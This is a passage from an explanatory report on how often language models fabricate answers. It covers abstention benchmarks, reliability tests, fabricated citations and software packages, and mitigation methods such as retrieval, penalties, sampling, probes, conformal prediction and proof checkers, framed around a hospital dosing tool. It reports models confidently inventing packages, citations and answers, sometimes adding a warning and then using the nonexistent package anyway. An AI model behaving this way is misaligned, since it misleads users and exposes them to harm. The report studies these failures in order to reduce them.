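Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why such information often has no effect. They studied ten open models, all much smaller than the leading ones. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others needed a document that they had removed. For the first token of each reply, they took the model's highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted its highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the model answered if the difference was positive and abstained if it was negative.

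This margin is the sum of contributions from the network's many components, so the researchers could see which ones pushed towards answering and at what stage. Typically, about 5% of the components had most influence on the choice. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Even when a model abstained, the push towards an answer grew through about the first 80% of the layers. The later correction was often too weak, and on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

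Strengthening the correction only partly solved the problem. When the researchers amplified the components that favour abstaining by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from about 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32% to about 42%. A small separate program did better by using each component's contribution instead of the total. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81% of cases, 12 percentage points more than the models' own margins, and declined only 13% of the answerable questions. This suggests that the models contained useful information that their outputs did not fully reflect.

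Anthropic found that refusal is the default and recognition suppresses it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that the push to answer comes first and the correction arrives late. The models and questions differed, so both descriptions may be accurate. In both, a signal against answering is present but doesn't prevent the answer. This fits the claim that training teaches models to guess, but neither study examined whether grading had weakened the signal. Nguyen and colleagues also examined only whether a model answered or abstained, not whether its answers were right, so their results don't explain wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most questions about a dose.

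### Errors despite having the facts

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the July 2026 study discussed above, tested whether models fail even when they have the relevant facts. The researchers paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. The tested models had to choose the scientist who matched. In one version they were given only the two names, and in another they were also given both profiles. Two separate questions checked whether each model could give the relevant fact about each scientist on its own. The test had 2,925 items, and the models could not search the web.

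| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where both facts were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
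| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

In most settings, the model had answered both fact questions correctly in more than half of its errors. It got both wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. A few of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

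Missing knowledge still makes errors much more likely. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning erred on 6% of the items for which it had both facts and on 37% of those for which it lacked at least one. Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions, so they are a poor basis for ranking it against the other models.

The researchers attribute the errors to priors, which are associations a model has learned from frequent repetition. If a description states that a physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, the strong link between relativity and Einstein may still lead the model to choose Einstein. They support this with a theorem, but it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidate answers. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that the model chooses the more frequent association.

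The researchers found that a simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the items, but every model made fewer errors on those items than on the rest. The researchers suggest that the errors come from links between a particular person and a particular award, institution or field. This remains a plausible guess because they could not examine the companies' training data to see how common such links were.

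A second test posed 500 everyday choices and stated the decisive constraint in each prompt. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer to the test pad or walk there without it. One model told the user to walk. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The researchers designed these questions as traps, so the rates don't show how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

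A similar error can occur when a model recommends an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The drug and its usual dose appear together very often in training text, but a single line in the patient's file may rule that dose out. A model could state correctly, if asked, that the drug builds up in such patients and still propose the usual dose. A hospital that tested the tool only on medical facts would miss this error.

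## How often current models are wrong

A model's error rate depends heavily on the questions and on whether it is allowed to decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, which few benchmarks do. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

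The questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out the ambiguous and easy ones. Each has one short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. For example, one is about the energy content of a type of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 24.8 counts as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong.

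The models cannot search the web. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model marks the answers.

The first version of the benchmark had 6,000 questions, and the current one, v1.1, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The results therefore show how models perform on difficult questions, and models probably make fewer errors on everyday ones.

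The benchmark's main score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. A model that is always right scores 100, and one that is always wrong scores −100.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

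This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misreads it by reporting that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss also reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, at most 55% of the model's responses were not correct, and it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly (4.2% of 55%).

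The hallucination rate can rank two models in the wrong order for somebody who wants few wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer 79 − 67 = 12% wrongly. The other 9% are abstentions and partial answers, which makes its hallucination rate 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower rate, 50%, and a net score of 48, which together imply that it answers about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Fable makes fewer errors despite its higher hallucination rate because it answers more questions correctly.

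### Choosing between two models

Gemini 4 Carbon abstains much more often than Fable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results for Gemini 4 Carbon at its high reasoning setting and compares it with Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model. The table converts the published scores into approximate responses per 1,000 questions. The counts of wrong and unanswered questions and Fable's rate are derived.

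| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 580 | 45 | 375 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% |

Fable gives 210 more correct answers than Carbon and 75 more wrong ones. Which of them is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer costs k points. The two models then score the same when

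790 − 120k = 580 − 45k

which gives k = 210/75 = 2.8. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.2. The net score sets k at 1, so it favours Fable. Carbon and Argon tie at k = 4, by the same method. Carbon is therefore the best of the three only if a wrong answer does between about 2.8 and 4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Above that, Argon is best.

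The same calculation shows when to use none of the models. A model that always abstains scores zero. Fable scores below zero when k is above about 6.6, Carbon when k is above about 13, and Argon when k is above about 24. If k is 100, as it might be for a drug dose, no doctor should act on an unchecked answer from any of these models to questions this hard. Checking changes the result because it makes a wrong answer less harmful.

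These scores also depend on the instructions the models are given. A hospital could tell Fable to answer only when it is almost certain, and Fable might then make fewer errors than Carbon while still answering more questions. The published results don't include such a test.

### Progress in one year

When Jackson and colleagues first ran the test, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, answering 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% wrongly. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about half of all the questions.

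By April 2026, the best net score that Artificial Analysis listed was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Fable scored its 67 on the newer set of questions, on which most models score lower than on the old one, so comparing the two scores understates the improvement. In a year, the leading model's share of wrong answers fell from about 31% to 12%, and its share of correct answers more than doubled.

Models have become better at abstaining as well as at recalling facts. When GPT-5 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about four times in five rather than abstaining. Carbon does so about one time in nine. Leading models can therefore recognise many gaps in their knowledge, at least when a question has a short factual answer and the instructions encourage abstention. This weakens the premise that nobody can foresee which answers will be wrong, because models now abstain on many questions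 they would probably have got wrong. But the test doesn't show how often Carbon declined a question it would have answered correctly.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models and found that the overall score hardly changed. But a model can get different questions wrong on each run and still have a stable average, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on a particular answer.

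*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often current models are wrong on tasks that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. Its 544 questions are grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

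The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% when one correct answer within a family of questions was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models could nearly always answer correctly, but some did so very inconsistently.

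Rojas's conclusion that the best model gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong is far higher than a random sample of easy questions would show, because the researchers chose questions that models get wrong. They kept a question as the basis for a family of questions only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they required that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which matter little for a tool that reads only text but a lot for one that reads scans or photographs of drug labels.

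The drop from single attempts to whole families is mostly what arithmetic predicts. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each of four answers right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all four right is 0.98^4, or about 92%. The effect is much larger over long tasks:

| Chance of getting one step right | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
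| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step would therefore fail about one in ten 100-step tasks. The hospital tool that proposes 500 doses a day, one in a thousand of them dangerous, would propose at least one dangerous dose on about 39% of days (1 − 0.999^500).

Real errors are not independent, so results can be better or worse than those in the table. An agent that corrects its own mistakes will finish more tasks, while one that builds on an early mistake may get all the later steps wrong. If errors are concentrated in one kind of case, such as toddlers on blood-filtering machines, most days will be free of errors, but every such patient will be in danger.

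### When one fabrication spoils the work

In much professional work, a single false statement in a long document can do serious damage. A court will not excuse an invented precedent because the other 20 citations are real. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The benchmark gives agents 120 private legal tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares it with the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a material fabrication receives no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

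Requiring every statement to be correct makes high scores hard to reach. If a memo contains 40 factual statements and each independently has a 99.5% chance of being true, the chance that all 40 are true is about 82%. A benchmark that awarded points for each statement would give the same agent about 99.5%. The lower figure is more useful to a lawyer who must sign the memo, because it means about 18% of such memos would need correcting.

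### Whether errors can be predicted

If models erred mainly on certain kinds of request, a hospital could send those requests to a person and rely more on the model for the rest. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether they do, although it covers only programming. The researchers wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, then gave them all to 17 models whose weights are public. Some of the impossible requests asked for algorithms that mathematicians have proved impossible, and others named software packages that do not exist.

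The models fabricated a solution to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They refused a possible request only once in 1,547 responses. A language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 130 of a sample of 138.

Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in the results, while differences between models explained 15%. Thirty-three of the requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. One of these was a request for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with installation instructions, examples, a list of options and a security tip. An attacker could publish malicious software under that name, and anyone who followed the instructions would install it.

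Larger models were much better at recognising some kinds of impossible request. On theoretical impossibilities, the smallest models fabricated 84% of the time and the largest 32%. On packages and features that do not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. A larger model can work out that an algorithm is impossible, but it cannot deduce whether somebody has published a package with a particular name. Nor can it deduce the arbitrary facts in Kalai and colleagues' theory, such as birthdays.

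Presenting a task as routine work instead of asking a question about it raised the fabrication rate by 21 percentage points. The models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but fabricated 94% of the time when a fictional name was spelled correctly. The requests most likely to lead to fabrication therefore looked ordinary, so it is hard for a person to pick them out in advance.

Two thirds of the fabrications came with no caveat. Stronger models added caveats more often, but some produced a warning that a package might not exist, followed by code that used it anyway. This fits the earlier finding that models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

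Dasu and colleagues designed their requests as traps and did not test the leading closed models, so their rates would be a poor estimate of how often programmers encounter fabrications in practice. The pattern of errors is more informative than the rates. A request's topic gives some warning of errors, as the visual failures in Humanity's First Exam also show, but within a risky topic, users cannot reliably tell good answers from bad by the look of the request or the tone of the reply.

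The best model to choose also depends on the topic. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Those models are out of date, but a hospital should still look at the health scores before the overall ranking.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Changing a model's settings can affect its error rate as much as switching models. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at the medium reasoning setting and 11% at the high one. A hospital that chose Carbon for the lower figure and then turned up the reasoning to get better answers would have a tool that guesses more often. The hospital would also need to include instructions about abstaining, since a prompt that never mentions it may produce more guesses than the benchmark's prompt.

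Training on published questions seems to be a smaller problem. Artificial Analysis found that the net scores of 86 models differed by an average of only 0.2 points between public and private questions.

AA-Omniscience also counts every wrong answer equally, whether it gets a date wrong by a year or recommends a tenfold overdose. The 12% of questions that Fable answers wrongly could therefore include many dangerous errors or hardly any. Its short questions also don't test whether a model would overlook kidney failure recorded on page 30 of a patient's file, or leave out a warning that nobody had asked for. In a hospital, the model might have search tools and the patient's records, which could prevent some errors and introduce others.

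The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested something closer to ordinary use for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff judged whether the answers were accurate, up to date, consistent, balanced and open about uncertainty and sources.

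Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes gave old information as if it were current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. The study asked only 22 questions, too few to give a general error rate, but it found errors that a single run of a benchmark with fixed answers would probably miss. Medical guidance also changes over time and differs between countries, so a dosing tool that passed every test in spring could give outdated advice by autumn.

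## Methods for reducing fabrication

Developers usually deal with missing or outdated knowledge through retrieval, searching for relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. They can also train a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, or use another program to flag doubtful answers. For a few kinds of output, mainly mathematical proofs, a program can check the whole answer.

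### Retrieval and citation

A retrieval system splits a collection of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines, into short passages. When someone asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best by comparing either words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The software adds these passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The model can then copy facts that were missing from its training data, such as the drug dose for a toddler on a blood-filtering machine.

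Waiting for better models is not a dependable way to reduce fabrication. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate of fabricated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 fabricated them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

If the software accepts only citations to documents that the search found, every citation will lead to a real document. But the search may still find the wrong document, or the model may misstate what a document says.

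LexisNexis initially advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of them accurately and with proper support.

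Some of the errors would pass any check that only looks up the citation. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it described a real case that another judge had decided. The search probably found that case because the plaintiff was named William Luther. In another answer, Lexis+ AI cited a real decision that was still good law, but relied on that decision's description of an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had since overruled.

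Most search programs rank documents by how similar their text is to the question, but whether a court decision applies also depends on which court made it, when, and how later courts treated it. The same problem arises in medicine, where a guideline for adults may use nearly the same words as a question about a child.

### How much web search helps

The clearest evidence comes from running the same model with and without search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluHard* with two leading models of late 2025, asking difficult questions and two follow-ups to each. Outside coding, they checked individual claims against the sources the model cited, so a true claim with the wrong source counts as an error. In coding, they counted responses that used nonexistent packages or functions.

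| Error rate without search → with search | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% → 33% | 84% → 30% | 86% → 29% | 26% → 29% | 60% → 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% → 36% | 75% → 53% | 74% → 49% | 32% → 16% | 54% → 38% |

Search cut Claude's errors on medical guidelines by two thirds, but it did not reduce Claude's errors on coding or GPT-5.2's on legal cases. It was also much better at preventing bad references than misstatements of good ones. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6%, while the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 74% to 52%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files directly and so probably cited many papers without reading the details.

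A working link is weak evidence that a claim is true. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. For the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

With more searching, sources supported a smaller share of the models' claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

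Their scoring may exaggerate the problem because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counts a claim as a failure even when the cited page merely omits it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which sources supported 78% to 94% of claims, though that benchmark tested other systems on other tasks. The paper also reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses such systems cite are fabricated.

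*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the suspicion that combining sources leads to errors. The study traced errors, including missing citations, through three open-source research systems in which agents pass notes to one another. Agents that summarised or quoted one document at a time made errors in about 1% to 15% of their sampled sentences or extracts. In one system, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%. A hospital tool that works from a single guideline page should therefore be safer than one that merges twenty web pages, although the study did not include medical tools.

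Even a low error rate per claim can leave errors in many answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested four models with two search methods on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best combination, GPT-5 with keyword search, left only 1.5% of claims unsupported in its answers on data protection. But an average answer made about 18 claims, and 20% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. With embeddings instead of keyword search, that figure rose to 36%, so a buyer needs to test the model and the search program together.

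Das and colleagues also found high error rates on questions that rest on a false premise. Retrieval does not remove this weakness, because it searches for documents that match the question as written. A doctor who asks for a dose, wrongly assuming that the patient's kidneys are healthy, may get a well-cited answer for healthy kidneys.

Questions that require many documents to answer remain hard for commercial tools. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the American states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a specialised tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. It keeps each provision together with the definitions and cross-references it depends on.

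Many of STARA's apparent errors were actually gaps in the answer key, which government lawyers had spent months compiling. Correcting those gaps raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so 92% is not comparable with 58% or 64%. But the gaps show that a human reference can also be wrong, which makes any measured error rate less certain.

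### Declining to answer

A model will still be asked questions that neither its training nor its documents can answer. How sure it should be before answering depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses L points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

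Someone who wants an answer only when the model is more than t confident should set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. For a drug dose, the threshold might be 0.99, which gives a penalty of 99.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question itself, as some exams do, because a model can't take account of a penalty that appears only in the marking. They tried this in their *Nature* paper with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of 2025. They also tested it together with the precaution described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers are inconsistent. At a penalty of 1, the average scores per question were:

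| Model | Rule not stated | Rule not stated, two answers compared | Rule stated | Rule stated, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Each measure helped every model, and the two together worked best. But without the comparison, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a model that never answers, even though the instructions stated the rule. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

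Comparing two answers also raised the scores at those penalties. With this comparison but without the rule, GPT-5 answered 42% of questions correctly and still got 14% wrong, for an average score of 0 per question at a penalty of 3 and −0.84 at a penalty of 9.

The experiment also bears on why developers leave such precautions out. When wrong answers carry no penalty and the model is told always to guess, abstaining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Accuracy rose slightly for all four models. A company that competes on test scores would therefore have a reason to adopt the method if the tests stated their scoring rules.

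Newer models decline questions more readily. Based on the AA-Omniscience results above, Gemini 4 Argon's score would stay above zero up to a penalty of about 24, which is still far below 99. The comparison is rough because the questions are different.

Developers can also reward well-calibrated confidence during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence q with each answer and gave them a reward of c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.24 if it states 95%. The average reward is highest when q equals p, the true probability that the answer is right. That maximum is p², so greater accuracy also increases the reward. The researchers report much better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

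A model trained with this reward may still be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and it may be well calibrated on the training questions but poorly calibrated for patients on a new ward.

### Disagreement between samples

Asking the same question several times can expose a guess. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. The software samples, say, ten answers and groups them by meaning, so that "500 mg twice a day" and "0.5 g every 12 hours" belong together. A language model typically decides whether two answers mean the same. The software then calculates

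entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of six, three and one gives about 1.3, and ten different answers give about 3.3. The software flags any question whose entropy is above a chosen limit.

In the researchers' tests, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% when answers were not grouped by meaning, because differences in wording then counted as uncertainty.

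This method misses any error that the model repeats every time, because such an error has an entropy of 0, just like a reliable fact. It would have missed most of Qwen3-8B's errors in the earlier test on company finances.

Kalai and colleagues did better by comparing two answers, which removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A model guessing an obscure date will often guess a different one next time, but a model that misreads a rule may misread it the same way in every sample. A model that proposes the usual dose of a common antibiotic for a patient whose poor kidney function rules it out is likely to repeat the error.

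### Signals inside the network

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. A probe needs less because it uses the network's internal activity while the model writes a single answer. To build a probe, a developer collects answers labelled right or wrong and records the activations, the numbers the network computed while producing each answer. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each activation. For a new answer, it adds up the weighted activations and converts the total into a probability of error.

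Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to spot fabricated names, dates and citations as a model wrote them (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). With Llama 3.3 70B, the probe ranked a fabricated item above a genuine one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. The probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, which they had not been trained to do. Nguyen and colleagues' small program, described above, works in a similar way.

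A probe can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample, but only if the network's activations differ from those during a right answer. Hospitals usually cannot build probes themselves, because companies that sell closed models do not normally give customers access to the activations.

Rare errors are a problem for any detector because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a hospital's tool proposes 10,000 doses, ten of them dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. The probe will catch nine dangerous doses and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. Pharmacists who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss every alarm.

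### Conformal prediction

Unlike these detectors, conformal prediction guarantees a limit on the errors it misses. It does this by comparing each new case with past cases whose answers are known, and it needs no assumption about how good the model is.

Suppose a hospital wants its tool to give a short list of doses that includes the right one at least 80% of the time. It takes nine past patients whose correct dose specialists have settled, and looks up the probability that the tool gave to that dose for each patient:

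92%, 88%, 81%, 74%, 70%, 55%, 41%, 30%, 6%

The eighth highest is 30%, so for the next patient the tool lists every dose it assigns at least 30%. If it assigns 48% to 500 mg, 35% to 750 mg and 17% to 1,000 mg, it lists 500 mg and 750 mg.

This works because, if all ten patients come from the same population, the new patient is equally likely to take any of the ten places when they are ranked by the probability that the tool gives to each patient's correct dose. The new patient therefore has an eight in ten chance of ranking in the top eight, where the correct dose has a probability of at least 30% and so is on the list. With n past patients and a target of 1 − α, the hospital sets the cutoff at the probability in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the highest. A poor tool will also meet the target, but with longer lists.

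The 80% is an average in two respects. First, it averages over the past patients the hospital happened to pick. With only nine patients, the true long-run rate could easily be 65% or 95%, but with 999 it would nearly always be within three points of 80%.

The 80% figure is also an average over future patients. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them on dialysis, the list could include the right dose for 790 of the 900 others and for only 10 of the dialysis patients. That is 80% overall, but the tool would be useless and dangerous for dialysis patients. The hospital could set a separate threshold for them if it had enough past cases, but it can't do this for every rare condition.

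The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ systematically from the old ones. This could happen if the hospital opens a children's ward, a new guideline changes the correct doses, or the developer updates the model. The hospital would then need new cases with known answers, and it might not notice the change until some patients had received wrong doses.

Doctors could also misread the guarantee. The 80% covers all lists together, so it no longer applies if they act only on lists with a single dose. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) used a related method to decide when a model should decline, and kept the model's errors within a chosen limit on several sets of questions. Such a limit normally applies to all questions, including those the model declines. If the limit is 5% and the model declines 90% of the questions, half of its answers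 could be wrong.

### Independent checkers

In mathematics, developers can catch fabrication with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If a model invents a theorem halfway through, the program rejects the proof. Developers can therefore let an unreliable model try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of at least one valid proof, and the failures waste only computing time. Without a checker, about five of the 500 proofs would be valid, but developers would have no way to tell which.

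*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes one of the largest examples. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

A proof assistant cannot establish that the theorem is the one people wanted. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved a separate theorem, that this can happen with no outside force, according to Terence Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A checker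 accepts both proofs, so somebody has to read each statement to see whether it includes a force.

This matters more in medicine, where the intended statement is harder to write down. Engineers could prove that a dose calculator never recommends more than 1,200 mg a day. That proof would not show that 1,200 mg is safe for a particular child, or that a nurse entered the child's weight correctly. The limit is still useful as a runtime check that blocks any higher dose.

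No program can check a diagnosis in this way, because the sentences in a child's file can follow from one another whether or not the child has pneumonia. An X-ray or a blood test provides evidence, but either can be wrong. The true diagnosis sometimes emerges only weeks later, or never. Even recovery does not prove that the treatment was right, since the child might have recovered without it.

A program can confirm that a cited court case exists, but *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether the case supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. A lawyer could try to write all of this in formal logic and let a program check the reasoning, but would first have to decide, for example, whether a driver took "reasonable" care, which may be the point in dispute. Two competent judges can disagree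 about it, and a new case may raise a question that no earlier decision settles.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with citations | Cited documents exist, if the software allows only documents that the search found | The document may not apply or may not support the claim |
| Stating a penalty for errors | Nothing | The model may overestimate its chance of being right |
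| Training that rewards calibrated confidence | Nothing for new kinds of question | Confidence may be right on average but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Disagreement between samples | Nothing | It misses errors that the model repeats |
| Probes of internal activity | Nothing | It misses errors that leave no distinct signal, and false alarms can outnumber real ones |
| Conformal prediction | A chosen average success rate over similar cases | One group may fare far worse, and the guarantee fails when cases change |
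| Computer-checked proof | The stated theorem follows from the axioms, if the checker itself is sound | The theorem may not be the one that people intended |

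## Proving that a system is reliable enough

A method that halves a model's errors may still leave them too frequent. Before a system controls anything dangerous, safety engineers decide how often it may fail, given the harm a failure would do. They then look for evidence that the system stays within that limit.

### How rarely a critical system may fail

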